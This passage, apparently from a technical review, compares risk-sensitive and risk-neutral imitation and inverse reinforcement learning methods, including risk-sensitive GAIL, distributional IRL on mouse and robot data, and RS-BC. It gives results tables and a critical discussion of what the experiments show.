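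Their second task simulated passengers who wanted a ride across Washington, D.C., and could accept the current price or wait for it to change. Travel times and price changes came from Uber data. Ratliff and Mazumdar again recovered the passengers' policies closely, with average distances between about 0.001 and 0.013. Both experiments show that the estimation method works when its assumptions hold, but they provide no evidence about how real passengers respond to risk.

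Lacotte and colleagues included a risk-neutral method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in their comparison. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. It uses the same causal entropy as the maximum-entropy model, but it is designed to produce a policy rather than estimate the expert's costs. They also tested an earlier method, RAIL, which penalises the learner's worst runs but does not account for the expert's.

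The 2017 paper that introduced RAIL reported that GAIL reproduced tail risk poorly. Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL software and did not see this. They were not surprised, because the original tasks were deterministic and the only randomness came from the policy. For a better test, they added noise to four standard control tasks. In CartPole, for example, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, one of the two available pushes had a random strength 20% of the time.

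The table shows the mean cost plus a multiple of CVaR at level 0.3, so lower numbers are better. The multiple is 0.5 for the first two tasks and 0.05 for the other two. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over ten repetitions.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −479 | −350 ± 31 | −398 ± 11 | −425 ± 11 |
| Pendulum | 362 | 1,656 ± 63 | 1,973 ± 106 | 1,616 ± 109 |
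| Hopper | −6,375 | −5,673 ± 202 | −5,895 ± 231 | −5,882 ± 209 |
| Walker | −7,973 | −6,809 ± 269 | −7,194 ± 251 | −7,226 ± 239 |

The risk-sensitive version had a better average than GAIL on all four tasks, but the intervals overlapped on all but CartPole. Most of the improvement in CartPole was in the tail. CVaR fell from −109 with GAIL to −208, while mean cost fell from −296 to −319. In Pendulum, RAIL did much worse than GAIL, so adding risk aversion without regard to the expert can make imitation worse.

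Lacotte and colleagues also report averages over only the best ten of the last hundred policies. On this measure, the gap between GAIL and the risk-sensitive version shrinks in CartPole, from 75 to 14, but grows in the other three tasks. In Pendulum, the risk-sensitive version scores 1,023 ± 138 and GAIL scores 1,362 ± 68. However, choosing the best policies requires the true costs, which someone imitating an expert would not normally have. It also favours methods whose policies vary more between training steps.

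The Hopper and Walker results do not show that the method can capture an expert's caution. Lacotte and colleagues trained those experts on the ordinary, deterministic tasks and added noise to the costs afterwards, so the experts never had a risk to avoid. In all four tasks, the risk-sensitive version, unlike GAIL, was also given the CVaR level later used to score it.

### Larger tasks and animal behaviour

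More recent work has moved to learning from fixed recordings, without a simulator for the learner to practise in. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method of this kind on a small grid, on recordings of mice and on simulated robots. The method's risk measure is fixed in advance, so the tests assess imitation and the learning of random rewards, but not whether an analyst can infer an expert's attitude to risk.

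The grid has two goals, one with a reliable reward and one with a variable reward that has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A risk-averse agent went to the reliable goal in 9 of 10 runs. From these runs, the new method found both goals and identified which one was variable. The comparison method, Bayesian IRL, recovered the average rewards reasonably well but not the variance, and it wrongly assigned high rewards to one corner of the grid. The new method's success depends on assuming that the agent dislikes risk, because a risk-neutral agent that expected a smaller reward from the variable goal would also have avoided it.

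The mouse data consist of 159 sequences of spontaneous behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing, with simultaneous recordings of dopamine in part of the brain. The researchers inferred rewards from the behaviour and compared them with the dopamine signal. The average inferred reward correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, the best result among the methods they tried. A version with skewed reward distributions also matched the spread of the signal better than Bayesian IRL did. The comparison does not isolate the effect of risk, because the methods differ in both how they represent rewards and how they learn the policy.

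For the robot tasks, the researchers added rare penalties to three simulated walking and running robots. The running robot (HalfCheetah), for instance, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points whenever it went too fast. The researchers trained experts to minimise CVaR and gave each method ten demonstrations. They repeated the test on standard versions of the tasks without random penalties. The table shows each method's average score as a percentage of the expert's. The two baselines in the middle columns are risk-neutral and based on maximum entropy, while behaviour cloning learns to copy the expert's action in each state.

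| Task | Distributional IRL | Offline ML-IRL | ValueDICE | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random penalties | 98 | 23 | 36 | 80 |
| Hopper, random penalties | 99 | 22 | 29 | 39 |
| Walker2d, random penalties | 103 | 16 | 54 | 89 |
| HalfCheetah, standard | 64 | 92 | 41 | 5 |
| Hopper, standard | 97 | 95 | 88 | 92 |
| Walker2d, standard | 85 | 78 | 59 | 52 |

With random penalties, the risk-neutral baselines did very badly, but they also did worse than behaviour cloning, which has no risk measure either, so ignoring risk cannot fully explain their results. According to the paper, another reason for Offline ML-IRL's low scores is that it relies on a model of the environment learned from additional data. Those data came from agents trained on the original rewards, so they did not match the new experts' behaviour.

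On the standard HalfCheetah task, which has no random penalty to avoid, the result is reversed. Offline ML-IRL, the risk-neutral method, reached 92% of the expert's score, while the distributional method reached 64%. But offline ML-IRL had more data, and the distributional method also reached 92% when given the same amount. Dataset size therefore accounted for the entire difference, and it may also have affected the comparisons in the other rows.

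In the most informative experiment, the researchers compared six versions of their method on HalfCheetah, with skewed random rewards and a risk-averse expert. They rescaled the scores so that the worst version had 0 and the best had 1. The versions differed in whether the learned reward was random or fixed, whether the method matched only average total rewards or their whole distributions, and whether it estimated only the average future reward or its whole distribution, which it needs to apply a risk measure. The table shows the four versions that learned a random reward. The other two learned a fixed reward and matched only averages. Of these, the one that estimated the average future reward scored 0.22, and the one that estimated its whole distribution scored 0.

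| What the method matches | Estimates average future reward | Estimates its whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Whole distribution of total reward | 0.67 ± 0.31 | 1.00 |

Estimating the whole distribution of future rewards lowered the score when the method matched only averages, but raised it when the method matched distributions. A risk-sensitive way of choosing actions may therefore not help if the rest of the method ignores risk. The second result is uncertain because the 0.67 has a wide range, and the rescaled scores don't show how large the differences are in the original units.

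### When the expert remembers past rewards

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, identify a different reason why a standard method might fail to reproduce an expert's risk-taking. Most imitation methods assume that behaviour depends only on the current state and the time, but an expert may take more chances after a good start. The paper's method, RS-BC, is behaviour cloning with the reward earned so far added to the state, so it requires the analyst to know the reward.

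The comparison used 50 small random decision problems with random experts. Each problem had two states, two actions and five steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The measure was how far the distribution of the learner's total reward was from the expert's, so lower numbers are better.

| Expert | Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on past behaviour | RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
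| Depends on past behaviour | Behaviour cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Depends only on state and time | RS-BC | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Depends only on state and time | Behaviour cloning | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.003 |

When the expert's choices depended on the past, ordinary behaviour cloning stopped improving after a few hundred demonstrations, because it could not represent those choices however much data it had. When the expert used only the current state and time, behaviour cloning did better at every sample size, because it had fewer probabilities to estimate and lost nothing by ignoring the past.

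The advantage of remembering past rewards can also nearly disappear in larger problems. With 300 states and five actions, RS-BC had an error of 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations, compared with 0.174 for behaviour cloning. Most combinations of state and past reward were too rare to learn from. Lazzati and Metelli show that knowing the transition probabilities would help greatly. The same data were enough to estimate the expert's distribution of total reward with an error of 0.008, and an algorithm that knows the transitions can search for a policy that reproduces that distribution.

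These experiments involve no risk measure, and the experts are random policies with no particular attitude to risk, but the results are still relevant to comparing RS-IRL with RN-IRL. An expert who follows the nested risk-sensitive recursion chooses according to the current state and time, so it belongs in the lower half of the table. With enough demonstrations, plain copying will reproduce such an expert's good and bad outcomes in the same environment, no matter how risk-averse the expert is. A risk-sensitive model can still help when the environment changes or when demonstrations are scarce, as in the driving study, which had a single minute of training data.
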